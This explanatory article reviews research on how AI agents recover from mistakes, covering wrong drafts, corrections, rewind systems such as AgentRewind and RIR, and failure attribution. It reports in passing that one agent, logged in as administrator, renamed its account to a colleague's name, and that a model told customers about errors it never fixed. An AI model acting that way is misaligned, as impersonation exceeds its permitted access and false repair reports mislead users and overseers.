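Lower scores alone don't show that models follow the draft, since any long and confusing text might lower them. The Game of 24 provides a more direct test. The player combines four whole numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to make 24. Each attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where the branches join. The tree edit distance between two attempts is the smallest number of single-item insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one tree into the other.

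If the task is to make 24 from the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, a wrong draft might be ((1 + 2) + 3) + 4 = 10. The solution ((1 + 2) + 3) × 4 = 24 is one change away from this draft because it replaces only the last operation. The solution ((1 × 2) × 3) × 4 = 24 is three changes away because it replaces all three. Both solutions are correct, so the distance measures how much of the draft's structure a model kept, not how well it did.

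When models could see a wrong draft, their solutions resembled it more than when they could not. This remained true when the researchers removed the permission to reuse ideas. Accuracy also fell, from 78.3% to 41.6% for GPT-OSS-20B. The models tried to write new solutions but kept parts of the draft's structure.

Repeated revision can make this worse. When GPT-OSS-20B kept revising its own latest answer, its accuracy fell from round to round. Voting among independent attempts improved accuracy.

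### When the model knows that the draft is wrong

An agent that has received a correction has an advantage over these models because it does not have to find the error itself. Cheng and colleagues therefore repeated the test, using the prompt to tell the model several times that the draft's answer was incorrect and to warn it not to copy it. They also selected responses from the original runs where the model had found the error by itself. The table shows percentage accuracy on 21 problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT maths tournament.

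| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, labelled wrong | Wrong draft, model found the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 40.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 27.1 | 33.9 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 77.1 | 85.7 |
| Nemotron-7B | 63.1 | 54.2 | 59.2 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 42.9 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.3 | 34.2 | 33.9 | 46.3 |

Labelling the draft as wrong helped four of the six models, and it recovered most of the loss for Nemotron-32B. No model fully recovered the score it had without a draft. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label than without it, both on this maths set and on the three others. In the Game of 24, models still produced solutions that resembled the draft after they were told it was wrong.

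On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, five of the six models scored higher with the labelled draft than with no draft, probably because the label rules out one of the options. A correction can therefore add useful information as well as limit damage.

The scores in the last column are inflated because they include only responses in which the model had judged the draft correctly, and it was probably reasoning well in those responses anyway. Even so, GPT-OSS-20B scored far lower than it did without a draft. On graduate-level science questions, five of the six models did worse than without a draft, even after finding the error.

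Some evidence suggests that the same incomplete reversal happens inside a model. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a conversation about chakras in which a model had reinforced misleading ideas. The model criticised its replies when the experimenters asked it to review them, but this undid only part of the shift the conversation had caused in its internal representations. It is unclear how much the remaining shift affects later answers.

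People show a similar pattern, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Information keeps shaping their inferences after they learn it was false. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert examined the effect's causes in a 1994 paper, *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*. The pattern in models may have a different cause, so the comparison has limits. A harness can also delete a passage from a model's context, which nobody can do with a person's memory of a false report.

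### Two partial remedies

Cheng and colleagues tried cleaning the draft before the model used it. In the better of two versions, the model first writes a general strategy without seeing the draft. It then picks out the draft's correct steps that fit the strategy, and solves the problem seeing only those steps. On science questions, this raised Nemotron-32B's score from 49.4% to 68.5%, slightly above the 66.8% it scored without a draft. On code, it helped Qwen3-32B less, raising its score from 54.9% to 62.9%, still below the 75.8% it scored without a draft.

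The other version, in which the model simply rewrites the draft, was less reliable. It lowered Qwen3-32B's score on science questions from 34.2% to 27.0%, perhaps because the draft also misleads the model during rewriting. Both versions at least double the computation.

The researchers' second remedy was to fine-tune GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples. In half of them, the model finds an error in a draft and then solves the problem from the beginning without referring to the draft. In the other half, it confirms that a draft is correct and reuses the answer. With a wrong draft in the context, the trained model scored 40.6% on AIME 2024, up from 17.5%, but it gained only 2 to 7 points on the other three maths sets. When the draft was correct, it scored 22 to 28 points lower than before training.

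Both remedies work by removing the wrong text, which is an argument for deleting it from the history instead of only adding a note. How strongly this applies to an agent depends on the agent's next task. In these tests, the model had to solve the same problem that each draft had attempted in full. The accounts agent is in the same position when it recalculates revenue with the old calculation in view, but not when it moves on to an unrelated job.

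### Telling an agent that it has made a mistake

Repairing a mistake that has already changed something is harder than solving a maths problem again. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested how agents handle such mistakes. Ten open-weight models made 4,568 attempts at tasks in three simulated environments: customer service for a telecom company and a bank (τ²-bench), applications that carry out a series of scripted requests (BFCL), and a set of personal apps that the agent controls by writing code (AppWorld).

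From these attempts the researchers selected 129 checkpoints, each taken just after an agent had made a wrong change. In one case an agent switched on roaming for the wrong phone line and received a success message. None of the errors was planted. Twelve models then resumed from the same checkpoints, with the same history and the same state of the environment, and with one of four levels of help:

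- **No help.** The model simply carries on.
- **Notice.** One sentence: "Note: an earlier action taken in this conversation was a mistake."
- **Location.** The notice also identifies the wrong action, for example by its tool call and message number.
- **Repair plan.** The message explains the error and what it changed, gives a tested way to undo it if there is one, and reminds the agent when to involve the user.

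A full recovery required the agent to correct the error, finish the task, and leave other data intact. In customer service, the agent also had to tell the customer about the mistake. The table adds up the results from all three environments, with 1,437 runs at each level of help.

| Help | Corrected the error | Fully recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 (1.9%) | 22 (1.5%) |
| Notice | 33 (2.3%) | 27 (1.9%) |
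| Location | 33 (2.3%) | 24 (1.7%) |
| Repair plan | 151 (10.5%) | 72 (5.0%) |

Telling the models that there was an error made almost no difference, and neither did telling them where it was. Most did nothing about the wrong action, even when the message identified it and they could read it in their history. Only giving them a plan for fixing the error made a clear difference. This suggests that these models mainly have difficulty working out what a mistake has affected and how to correct it.

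The rates are low partly because many of the errors may not be fixable. The researchers proved that 15 of the 129 were impossible to undo and found no way to undo another 57. The other 57 had a tested fix. Of those it attempted, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 81% with a plan and 43% without one. Twelve of the errors with a tested fix were not corrected by any model.

GPT-6.1-sol, the strongest model in the main study, was the exception to the pattern. In customer service, it corrected 24% of the errors without help, 29% after a notice, 37% when given their location, and 42% when given a plan. Short corrections may work better as models improve. But in the tasks with scripted requests, neither a notice nor the location helped even this model.

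In all of these runs, the wrong change was still in place and the agent had to undo it. The accounts agent does not have to, because the reviewer has already restored the ledger. In a control experiment closer to this situation, the harness made the repair itself at 18 checkpoints, added it to the history as an ordinary tool call, and let ten models continue from each checkpoint, for a total of 180 runs. The completion rate was 44 percentage points higher than when the same models received no help. In 20 runs, however, the model undid the repair at least once, and in 17 of these the repair was missing at the end.

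A repaired environment stayed repaired in 160 of the 180 runs, even though the erroneous steps were still in the history. That is encouraging, but a relapse rate of one in nine is too high for an agent that keeps a company's ledger.

The relapses may have had causes other than the old text. The user's original request was also still in the context, and a model could misread it again in the same way. A model could also take an unrelated step that happened to reverse the repair. Comparing these runs with runs that have the same repaired environment but no erroneous steps in the history would test whether the old text caused the relapses.

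Most runs also continued a history that a different model had written, so they may not show how a model treats its own mistakes. Several models, including GPT-6.1-sol, ran with reasoning off or set to low. Written reasoning helped in the experiments by Park and colleagues and protected some models from self-conditioning, so more reasoning might have improved these results.

### When a correction is enough and what to put in it

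A correction is most likely to be enough when the error is recent and isolated, and few later results depend on it. If the reviewer had found the misread rate at step 13, one sentence would have corrected it, because the agent had not used the rate yet. At step 16, the correction would also have had to cover the revenue. By step 60, the error had also reached the tax figure, the summary, the plan and long-term memory.

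None of these experiments varied the number of dependents, so this is partly a judgement. But Feng and colleagues inserted a factual correction at different points in a model's reasoning about a maths problem, and early corrections recovered the most accuracy.

A good correction for the accounts agent at step 60 might read:

> In step 12, you read the exchange rate the wrong way round. The rate document is correct, and the rate is 1.25 dollars per euro, not 1.25 euros per dollar. Revenue is therefore €800,000 and the tax provision is €160,000. The ledger no longer contains either entry, so post both again with these figures. The saved instruction to multiply dollar invoices by 1.25 is also wrong. The invoice total, the 20% tax rate and the 40 supplier checks are still valid.

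The message identifies the false statement and supplies the replacement, so the model doesn't have to search for the error or work out what is true instead. It also gives new values for whatever depended on the false statement. In *SecondChance*, this kind of detail distinguished the repair plans from the notices. When Dokme and colleagues also listed the exact tool calls that would undo the error, the correction rate rose by another 14 points at the 18 checkpoints where they tried this.

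The message also gives the reason for the error. Including the reason has the least direct support in these experiments, but the agent learns from it that it can trust the document and should check the direction of any other rates it has read. The last sentence states what is still valid, which helps keep the agent from discarding sound conclusions, a tendency that Park and colleagues found.

Repeating a false figure in a correction can make the model more likely to write it again, so the example includes the misread rate only once and leaves out the old revenue and tax figures.

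Where the correction is placed may also matter. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) used a separate model to detect problems in customer-service conversations and insert a recovery plan into the agent's reasoning. This raised task success more than changing the agent's instructions did. The problems came from users' unclear or impossible requests, so the method may not work as well for an agent's own errors.

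An agent's reply to a correction is poor evidence that the correction has worked. When given a repair plan, gpt-oss-20b told the customer about the error in 61% of its customer-service runs at checkpoints with a tested fix, but it corrected none of the errors. The reviewer should check the next figures the accounts agent posts, whatever it replies.

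## Restoring the environment and restoring the agent are different operations

The reviewer in the accounts example restored the ledger from a backup and did nothing to the agent. Restoring the environment returns whatever the agent acts on, such as files or a ledger, to an earlier state. Restoring the agent does the same for its context window, working notes and long-term memory, along with any KV cache computed from them.

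Let cₜ be the agent's state at step t and sₜ the environment's state. In an ordinary run the two change together, so at step 60 the pair is (c₆₀, s₆₀). Restoring only the ledger to step 11, just before the misreading, gives (c₆₀, s₁₁), while restoring only the agent gives (c₁₁, s₆₀). Neither pair occurred during the run, and in both the agent's record of its actions disagrees with the ledger.

### Four combinations in the accounts example

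| Restored to step 11 | Ledger | Agent's context | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Revenue €1,250,000, tax €250,000 | The same figures | Files a tax return with the wrong figures |
| Ledger only | Neither entry | The wrong figures, marked as posted | Posts the wrong figures again |
| Agent only | Both wrong entries | No revenue or tax figure | Posts the correct figures on top of the wrong ones |
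| Both | Neither entry | No revenue or tax figure | Misreads the rate again |

If nobody restores anything, the agent's memory matches the ledger, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. But the agent's memory still shows which entries it posted, so once someone points out the mistake, the agent can find and reverse them.

If the reviewer restores only the ledger, the agent acts on beliefs about a state that no longer exists. It may notice that its entries are missing and post them again, much as models undid the harness's repair in 20 of the 180 control runs by Dokme and colleagues. Or it may file the tax return from its summary without checking the ledger, which now shows no revenue. If it tries to amend its tax entry by number, that number may now belong to an entry that a colleague posted after the restore.

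If the reviewer restores only the agent, the agent doesn't know about changes that are still in place. Suppose it reads the rate correctly this time and posts revenue of €800,000 and tax of €160,000. The wrong entries are still there, so the ledger shows revenue of €2,050,000 and tax of €410,000. An agent that checks the ledger first will find a revenue entry it doesn't remember making, and may leave it alone because it looks like a colleague's finished work.

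In their study of failed agents, Wang and colleagues describe a real run that could lead to the same confusion. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. If an operator rewound only the agent, the agent could search the chat for Alex Turner and find its own renamed account.

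Restoring both gives (c₁₁, s₁₁), a pair that did occur, so the agent's beliefs about the ledger are true. However, the agent has to repeat the 40 supplier checks, and it could misread the rate again because it has the same document and the same context. Choosing the restore point is a separate problem, because a matching pair can still contain the error. At step 14, for example, the ledger has no errors but the agent already has the wrong rate.

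Restoring both the environment and the agent reverts only what the snapshots contain. If the agent emailed its figures to a bank at step 50 and the reviewer restores both to an earlier step, the bank still has the email but the agent no longer remembers sending it. For that email, the result is the same as restoring only the agent.

### AgentRewind

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that restores an agent and its files together. Before each model response, the system saves a checkpoint dₜ = (cₜ, sₜ), where cₜ is the context and sₜ is the content of the working directory. It stores the directory snapshots in a separate repository using Git, the standard version-control program.

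The agent decides when to rewind. It calls one tool to list up to 80 earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each. It then calls a second tool with its chosen checkpoint and a note about the failed attempt, such as which assumptions proved false and what to try instead.

AgentRewind then ends the running process, restores the files, and starts a new process with the context from the checkpoint. It takes the earlier model replies and tool results from its log, so no command runs again. It then adds all the notes written so far to the restored context.

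To test the system, the team built MettleBench, a set of 82 long engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has a hidden, ordered checklist of 5 to 12 requirements, and a program checks the agent's files against it. After each submission, the agent learns only the first requirement it has failed to meet, and can keep working. A run ends when the files meet every requirement or when five submissions in a row fail at the same one. Runs have no limit on time or steps.

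All the requirements of a task apply to the same files, so meeting one can make another impossible. In one task, the agent must recover colleagues' deleted work from a code repository and also remove leaked passwords from its history. Removing the passwords properly means discarding everything that no branch points to, including the deleted work, so an agent that removes the passwords first destroys the work it has to recover.

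Zhuang and colleagues compared four strategies:

- **Continue.** The agent reads the feedback and keeps working from its current state.
- **Restart with Experiences.** After a failed submission, the harness resets the files and the context to the beginning and gives the agent a record of its earlier failures.
- **Safety Review.** The agent continues as usual, but a second model checks every action and blocks those it considers unsafe.
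- **AgentRewind.** The agent can continue or rewind.

The table gives averages over three runs. Progress is the share of the checklist that the agent met before the first unmet requirement.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4, tasks completed | GPT-5.4, progress | GPT-5.4 mini, tasks completed | GPT-5.4 mini, progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 81.4% | 33.7% | 64.6% |
| Restart with Experiences | 78.0% | 88.8% | 43.1% | 64.5% |
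| Safety Review | 34.1% | 54.4% | 36.2% | 64.5% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 94.3% | 51.2% | 73.5% |

AgentRewind's lead was statistically significant in every comparison except task completion against restarting with GPT-5.4 mini. Its lead over the best alternative was modest on tasks that took few steps under Continue and much larger on longer ones. With GPT-5.4 in two other harnesses, its task completion rate was 23 and 16 percentage points higher than with continuing.

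In one task, the agent had to repair Astropy, a software library for astronomy, and catalogue a set of image files. Six of the files had been deliberately damaged and had to stay unchanged. GPT-5.4 mini repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six damaged files with valid images.

When the agent simply continued, it later made replacements for the damaged files, but their contents did not match the originals. Restarting recovered the originals but threw away the finished repairs, and none of 26 attempts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the step just before it ran the catalogue program. It kept its repairs, had a note about what the wrong setting did, and completed the task.

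### What happened when a rewind restored only part of the state

Zhuang and colleagues then tested AgentRewind with one part switched off at a time, using GPT-5.4 on the same 82 tasks. Two of these versions correspond to the mismatched pairs in the accounts example.

| What a rewind restores | Note carried back | Tasks completed | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context and files | Yes | 87.8% | 94.3% |
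| Files only | Yes | 65.9% | 77.9% |
| Context only | Yes | 43.9% | 63.5% |
| Context and files | No | 51.2% | 69.4% |
| Nothing (Continue) | No | 62.2% | 81.4% |

Two of the three partial versions completed fewer tasks than an agent that could not rewind. Restoring only the context led to about 15 fewer completed tasks out of 82, and restoring everything without a note led to about 9 fewer. Restoring only the files led to about 3 more, but average progress was lower than with Continue, so it's doubtful that this version helped.

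The effect of restoring the files depends on whether the context is also restored, and vice versa. Compared with continuing, restoring only the files raised the completion rate by 3.7 points, and restoring only the context lowered it by 18.3. Restoring both raised it by 25.6 points, although the two separate effects add up to a 14.6-point drop.

The losses of 11 and 18 points are probably real, but the gain of 3.7 points could be chance. The standard deviation across GPT-5.4's repeated runs was only 1 to 2.5 points in the main comparison, though the team doesn't report one for the partial versions.

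It is less clear why the partial versions did badly. Each changed one setting and kept the rest of the system the same, apparently including the instructions that explain what a rewind does. An agent whose files had not been restored may therefore have assumed that they had been. Telling it that its old changes were still in place might have prevented much of the loss.

Restoring only the files may work less well in the accounts case than it did in the experiment. The agent in the experiment asked for the rewind and knew that its files had changed, whereas the accounts agent does not know that a reviewer has restored the ledger unless somebody tells it.

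The note may also matter less in ordinary use than the 37-point drop suggests. The experimenters set the model to choose the most likely output every time, so it is likely to make the same choice again when it returns to an identical context. Repeated failure at one requirement ends the run. With more random output, some second attempts would differ even without a note.

The experiment also does not show that wrong text in the context caused the 22-point difference between restoring everything and restoring only the files, because rewinding the context both removes the failed steps and makes the context shorter. Replacing the failed steps with neutral text of the same length would separate the two effects.

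The experiment also didn't test an agent that writes a note about its failure but restores nothing, so some of AgentRewind's gain could come from stopping to work out what went wrong. Another test partly controls for this. The team took 50 runs in which an agent using Continue had failed five times in a row, and made two identical copies of each final state. In both copies, the model learned about the repeated failure and had to work out what had gone wrong, but it could rewind in only one of them. It completed the task in 8% of the runs without rewind and 30% of the runs with it. Because both copies started from the same failure, this is the best evidence that rewinding itself helps, though most runs still failed with it.

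The benefit was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. AgentRewind completed 83.1% of them, compared with 78.7% for continuing and 70.8% for restarting, so it led continuing by about four tasks. MettleBench probably favours AgentRewind because its tasks are long and often involve operations that the agent's tools cannot reverse. However, the team checked that every MettleBench task can be solved without rewinding.

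In all of these tests, a program notified the agent that its work was wrong. An agent with an undetected error has no reason to rewind, so even with a system like AgentRewind, someone still has to find the error first, as the reviewer did in the accounts case.

### Rewind commands in coding tools

Some coding agents let the user choose what to restore. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, saves a checkpoint before each of the user's messages, and its `/rewind` command opens a menu of earlier ones. Cline, another coding assistant, takes a snapshot of the project's files after every tool use, as Cline's *Checkpoints* explains. The two tools offer the same three choices under different names:

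| What goes back | Claude Code | Cline |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | Restore code | Restore Files |
| Conversation only | Restore conversation | Restore Task Only |
| Both | Restore code and conversation | Restore Files & Task |

Cline recommends restoring only the files when the conversation is useful but the code changes broke something, and restoring only the conversation when the code is good but the discussion went off track. It recommends restoring both to start over from a known good state.

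This advice works if the user knows where the fault is. A reviewer who sees only the wrong ledger entries would restore the ledger and leave the misread exchange rate in the agent's context.

Restoring only the context did worst in the AgentRewind experiment, but there the agent usually rewound because something was wrong with its files. If the files are good, as in Cline's advice, the agent can read them again and continue. Restoring only the context is riskier with a ledger than with a folder of code, because an agent that repeats a step can post the same revenue twice, while writing the same file again only replaces it.

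Cline's *How I Learned to Stop Course-Correcting and Start Using Message Checkpoints* argues for restoring both the environment and the agent instead of correcting the agent in place. Corrections leave the model's earlier assumptions in the context and add text that it has to reconcile with them. The post advises users to find the message that sent the conversation off course, rewrite it using what they have learned since, and continue from there. The rewritten message serves the same purpose as AgentRewind's note. Claude Code makes this easy by putting the old message back in the input box for editing. The post promotes Cline's own feature without testing it, but the reasoning fits the finding that rewinding without a note did worse than continuing.

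Restoring both the environment and the agent in Claude Code can leave some changes in place. Claude Code tracks only the edits the agent makes with its file-editing tools. It doesn't undo file changes made by shell commands, and it usually doesn't undo edits by helper agents or other programs.

Suppose the agent edits a program with an editing tool and then overwrites a data file with a shell command. After the user restores both code and conversation, the program returns to its earlier version, but the data file stays overwritten and the agent no longer remembers overwriting it. If the agent made all its changes through shell commands, the menu has no option to restore code. Cline avoids this problem for files inside the project because it also takes a snapshot after each command.

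Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* explains that when its Agent Development Kit rewinds a session, the model "effectively forgets" the rewound interactions, but developers are responsible for restoring any external system. A rewind also leaves state that belongs to the user or the whole application unchanged. If the accounts agent had saved its rule to multiply by 1.25 in that state, the rule would survive and could mislead the agent again. The kit doesn't update the session's state, files and log in a single operation, so Google advises against rewinding a session while it is active.

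### Remembering effects that still stand

Restoring a snapshot can't take back a letter that has already been sent. Suppose that at step 50 the accounts agent writes to the company's bank that revenue is €1,250,000, and the reviewer later restores both the ledger and the agent to step 11. The agent works out the correct revenue and writes to the bank again, but it doesn't explain why the figures differ because it doesn't know about the first letter. It should have sent a correction that refers to the first letter, and to do that it needs a record of that letter in its restored context.

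Without such a record, an agent may repeat what it did. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that were restored to a point before they had made a payment. The agents paid again in all 10 trials, while none of 10 trials without a restore led to a duplicate payment.

A useful entry for the accounts agent would be: "At step 50 you wrote to the bank that revenue was €1,250,000. The figure was wrong, and you have not yet sent a correction." This brings the false figure back into the context, where it might influence the agent. The wording limits that risk by recording the figure as something the agent wrote to the bank. That record remains true after the correction, whereas a summary that gives revenue as €1,250,000 was false from the start.

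The agent should not be the only one writing this record. In AgentRewind, effects outside the working directory remain after a rewind, and the agent learns about those that came after the checkpoint only if it mentioned them in its note. It writes the note to explain a failed attempt, so it could easily leave out a letter it seemed to have sent successfully. The harness carries out every action, so it can record each one as it happens.

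The record must also be stored outside whatever the rewind restores. Khan (2026, *Resume Means Resume*) tested how five agent frameworks continue after an interruption, mostly using simple programs in place of language models. According to the documentation for one of them, CrewAI, restoring a checkpoint does not re-run completed work. Khan let one step finish and save its checkpoint, made the next step fail, and restored the checkpoint, but CrewAI ran the completed step again.

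Only a separate count of outside effects showed that the step had acted twice. The counter in the restored state was 11, the correct value for a single run of each step, because CrewAI had rebuilt the state from its starting values. If the step had charged a customer's card, the customer would have paid twice while the agent's state looked correct. Khan was testing recovery from crashes, but a deliberate rewind can hide a repeated action in the same way.

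Wang and colleagues note that agent frameworks often don't record which outside effects have already happened. Their sample provides little evidence of how much this matters, because none of the runs changed a shared or third-party system. For agents that send letters and make payments, restoring only the agent's own state would probably suffice less often than they estimated.

A log helps the agent only if the relevant entries return to its context. Google's kit keeps the rewound requests in its log for debugging and audits but leaves them out of what the model reads. A developer would have to copy the record of any remaining effects into the restored context. For the accounts agent, that record would cover the letter to the bank and the period when the ledger showed wrong figures.

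## Rewinding the history: how far back to go and what to keep

A harness can take an error out of an agent's context by rewinding, pruning or masking:

- **Rewinding** removes everything after a chosen point.
- **Pruning** removes one span and keeps the text that came after it.
- **Masking** replaces old tool output with a short placeholder and leaves the model's own replies as they were.

Suppose the reviewer of the accounts finds the misread exchange rate at step 32, before compaction, when every step is still in the context window. Pruning step 12 would remove the misreading, but step 15 would still contain the calculation 1,000,000 × 1.25 = €1,250,000, and step 20 a tax provision of 20% of that figure. The agent would continue with the wrong revenue and without the step that shows where the rate came from. If the reviewer found the error at step 60 instead, pruning step 12 would not change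 the context, because compaction would already have replaced that step with a summary that contains the wrong revenue.

Masking would do harm here. The tool output at step 12 is the correct rate document, and the misreading is in the model's reply. Replacing the output with a placeholder would hide the correct rate while the wrong one stayed in the history. Masking makes more sense when a tool has returned a false value, but then any reply that repeats the value has to be removed too.

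Rewinding to step 11 removes the misreading and everything in the context that followed from it, without anyone having to identify the affected steps, but it also removes the 40 supplier checks. Pruning steps 12, 15 and 20 would keep the checks, but only if the harness has a reliable record of which steps used the rate. Pruning also takes more computation. After a rewind, the remaining text is the beginning of the old prompt, so the server can reuse its KV cache, whereas after pruning it has to recompute everything after the gap.

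A practical compromise is to rewind and carry the valid results over in a note. This requires a person or program to find the root error and decide what goes into the note.

### Finding the root error

Researchers call this task failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for it, Who&When, with 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The goal is to find the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, provided that the later steps are adjusted to match. Correcting the revenue at step 15 would also have fixed the accounts, but the misreading at step 12 is the decisive error because it came earlier.

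People also find this hard. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o search the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly splitting it in half and keeping the half that seemed to contain the mistake. Going step by step was best at finding the exact step, but it succeeded in only 14.2% of cases, compared with about 11.6% for a random choice. Reading the whole log at once was worse than chance at finding the step, though it named the responsible agent 53.5% of the time. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the errors.

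Later work has improved on this considerably. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model map which steps used content from which earlier steps. The model then lists steps that may have violated the task's requirements, and traces where each suspect step got its information and what later steps did with it. Finally, it compares the suspect steps by judging, for each one, whether a correct alternative was available at that point and whether choosing it would have made the task succeed. For long logs, the model works on one segment at a time, with the full text of that segment and summaries of the others.

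In one of their examples, an agent retrieved film rankings at step 12, a second agent compared two of the rankings at step 16, and the team reported at step 19 that the two rankings shared five films. The correct number was six. The retrieved table included the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, so DeFA identified step 16 rather than step 12 as the decisive error. A reviewer of the accounts likewise has to determine whether the source was wrong or was misread.

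The links between steps seem to contribute a lot to accuracy. When Deng and colleagues hid the links from the model at the final comparison but kept the list of suspects the same, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler method. It trains a small statistical model on failed runs with labelled errors, then uses the model to score each step by the words and word fragments in it. The table shows how often each approach found the exact step.

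| Approach | Failures tested | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step | Who&When | 14.2% |
| DeFA | Who&When | 49–53% |
| DeFA | Who&When, logs of 33–130 steps | 17% |
| DeFA | Who&When Pro, planted errors | 76–80% |
| RecordRoute | Who&When Pro, planted errors | 88.5% |
| RecordRoute | TraceElephant, natural errors | 27.1% |

The high scores come from Who&When Pro, a 2026 benchmark in which researchers planted the errors. RecordRoute still found 86.8% of them when Duan and colleagues hid the content words and the task, so it may be detecting how planted errors are written rather than what is wrong with them. The last row is a better guide to finding errors that an agent makes on its own in a real run.

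A reviewer may not need the exact step, though, because checking three candidate steps by hand is quick. On 126 short logs with natural errors, RecordRoute ranked the right step first only 37% of the time but in the top three 78% of the time.

The strongest models may need less help finding the failing step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other recent models for it directly. The models found it in 43% to 52% of the shorter Who&When logs and 25% to 39% of the longer ones. These results are close to DeFA's, but Deng and colleagues tested DeFA with other models, so it's unclear how much mapping the steps would help the strongest ones. *DCFA* (2026), another method that maps dependencies, also becomes less reliable on very long or highly branching logs.

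### Is there always a step to go back to?

Some of these scores depend on how people chose the labels. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that a rule that always names the last step as the error is right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of customer-service runs. In most of those runs the agent stopped too early, and the label marks where it stopped.

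They also replayed 596 failed runs to look for a step that had put the goal out of reach. Only 11.1% had one, though the share varied a lot and reached 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks. An agent that merely stopped too early doesn't need a rewind, because it can continue from where it is.

Other runs have more than one root error. Of the 143 annotated runs that Naagarajan and Streif examined, 81% contained several errors. Rewinding to before the first error removes them all from the context but may throw away a lot of good work.

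The fault may also lie outside the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises ruling out a broken test or environment before blaming the agent, and recording the cause as unresolved when the evidence doesn't show which was at fault. If the rate document had been wrong, an agent rewound to step 11 would read the same wrong document again.

The accounts reviewer has an advantage over most of these methods in knowing a wrong figure and its correct value. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct final answer, its step-by-step accuracy rose from 15.3% to 25.5% on the shorter logs but didn't improve on the longer ones. The reviewer can also trace the revenue figure from the ledger back to step 15, and from there to the rate at step 12.

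If the reviewer can't decide between two steps, the earlier one is usually safer. Going back to step 8 instead of step 11 means repeating three extra steps, but going back only to step 14 leaves the wrong rate in the context, and the agent will calculate €1,250,000 again. Benchmarks that accept any guess within a few steps of the error don't measure this difference, because they give the same score to guesses that are slightly too early and slightly too late.

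### Rollback-Induced Reflection

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, present a method that decides when to rewind, how far, and what to keep. They call it Rollback-Induced Reflection, or RIR. It saves a checkpoint of the environment and the context before every action, and then works as follows:

1. **Trigger a review.** The agent can ask for a rewind and give a reason, but it can't choose the checkpoint. The harness also schedules reviews by itself. In either case, a reviewer, which is the same language model with different instructions, decides whether the agent should continue or rewind. If the agent continues, the reviewer gives an urgency ρ between 0 and 1, and the next review comes after L = L_min + (1 − ρ)(L_max − L_min) steps. With the default limits of 4 and 8 steps, an urgency of 0.75 means a review after 5 steps.
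2. **Narrow down the cause.** If the reviewer decides on a rewind, the model reads the history and the reviewer's diagnosis and picks a range of checkpoints around the likely cause.
3. **Choose a checkpoint.** The model compares short descriptions of the checkpoints in that range and picks the latest one that escapes the failure, meaning that the condition that caused the failure is absent there. Going back further would only discard more good work.
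4. **Write down what to keep.** The model updates a memory that is stored outside the checkpoints, so the rewind can't erase it.
5. **Restore.** The harness restores the environment and the context, and puts the updated memory into the agent's instructions.

The memory has four parts. The table shows what they might contain after a rewind of the accounts agent to step 11.

| Part | Possible content | At each rewind |
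|---|---|---|
| Task objective | Close the company's accounts in euros | Stays the same |
| Environment model | The rate document gives dollars per euro | Grows |
| Attempt history | An earlier attempt checked 40 suppliers' bank details, with these results | Grows |
| Failure analysis | The earlier attempt read the rate as euros per dollar, so its revenue was too high | Replaced |

None of these parts describes the current state, such as what is in the ledger now. The agent gets that from the restored checkpoint.

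The whole operation can be written as

(cₜ, sₜ, M) → (cₜ₋ₖ, sₜ₋ₖ, M⁺),

where c and s are again the context and the environment, M is the memory before the rewind, M⁺ the updated memory, and k the number of steps undone. Rewinding the accounts agent from step 60 to step 11 means k = 49. With k = 0 the agent only gets a new memory, and with k = t it starts again from the beginning.

RIR would probably not have caught the accounts error by itself. The reviewer's instructions are to look for an agent that is stuck, for example one that loops or repeats actions without effect, but the accounts agent makes steady progress with a wrong number. A person or an outside check would have to flag the error, and RIR could then help to choose the checkpoint and write the memory.

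An undetected error could also survive a rewind in the environment model. The reviewer adds to it at every review, even when it decides to continue, and a rewind removes nothing from it. If the reviewer misread the rate document at step 16 as the agent did, it could store "1.25 euros per dollar" as a fact. The agent would then find the wrong rate in its instructions after every rewind.

### Why the theorem doesn't guarantee better results

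Yu and colleagues prove a theorem about the best results a recovery method could achieve. Compare a method that may choose any available k with one that may choose only some of them, such as a method that always restarts. If everything else is equal, the first can do whatever the second can, so its best possible success rate is at least as high:

V\*(any k) ≥ V\*(restricted k).

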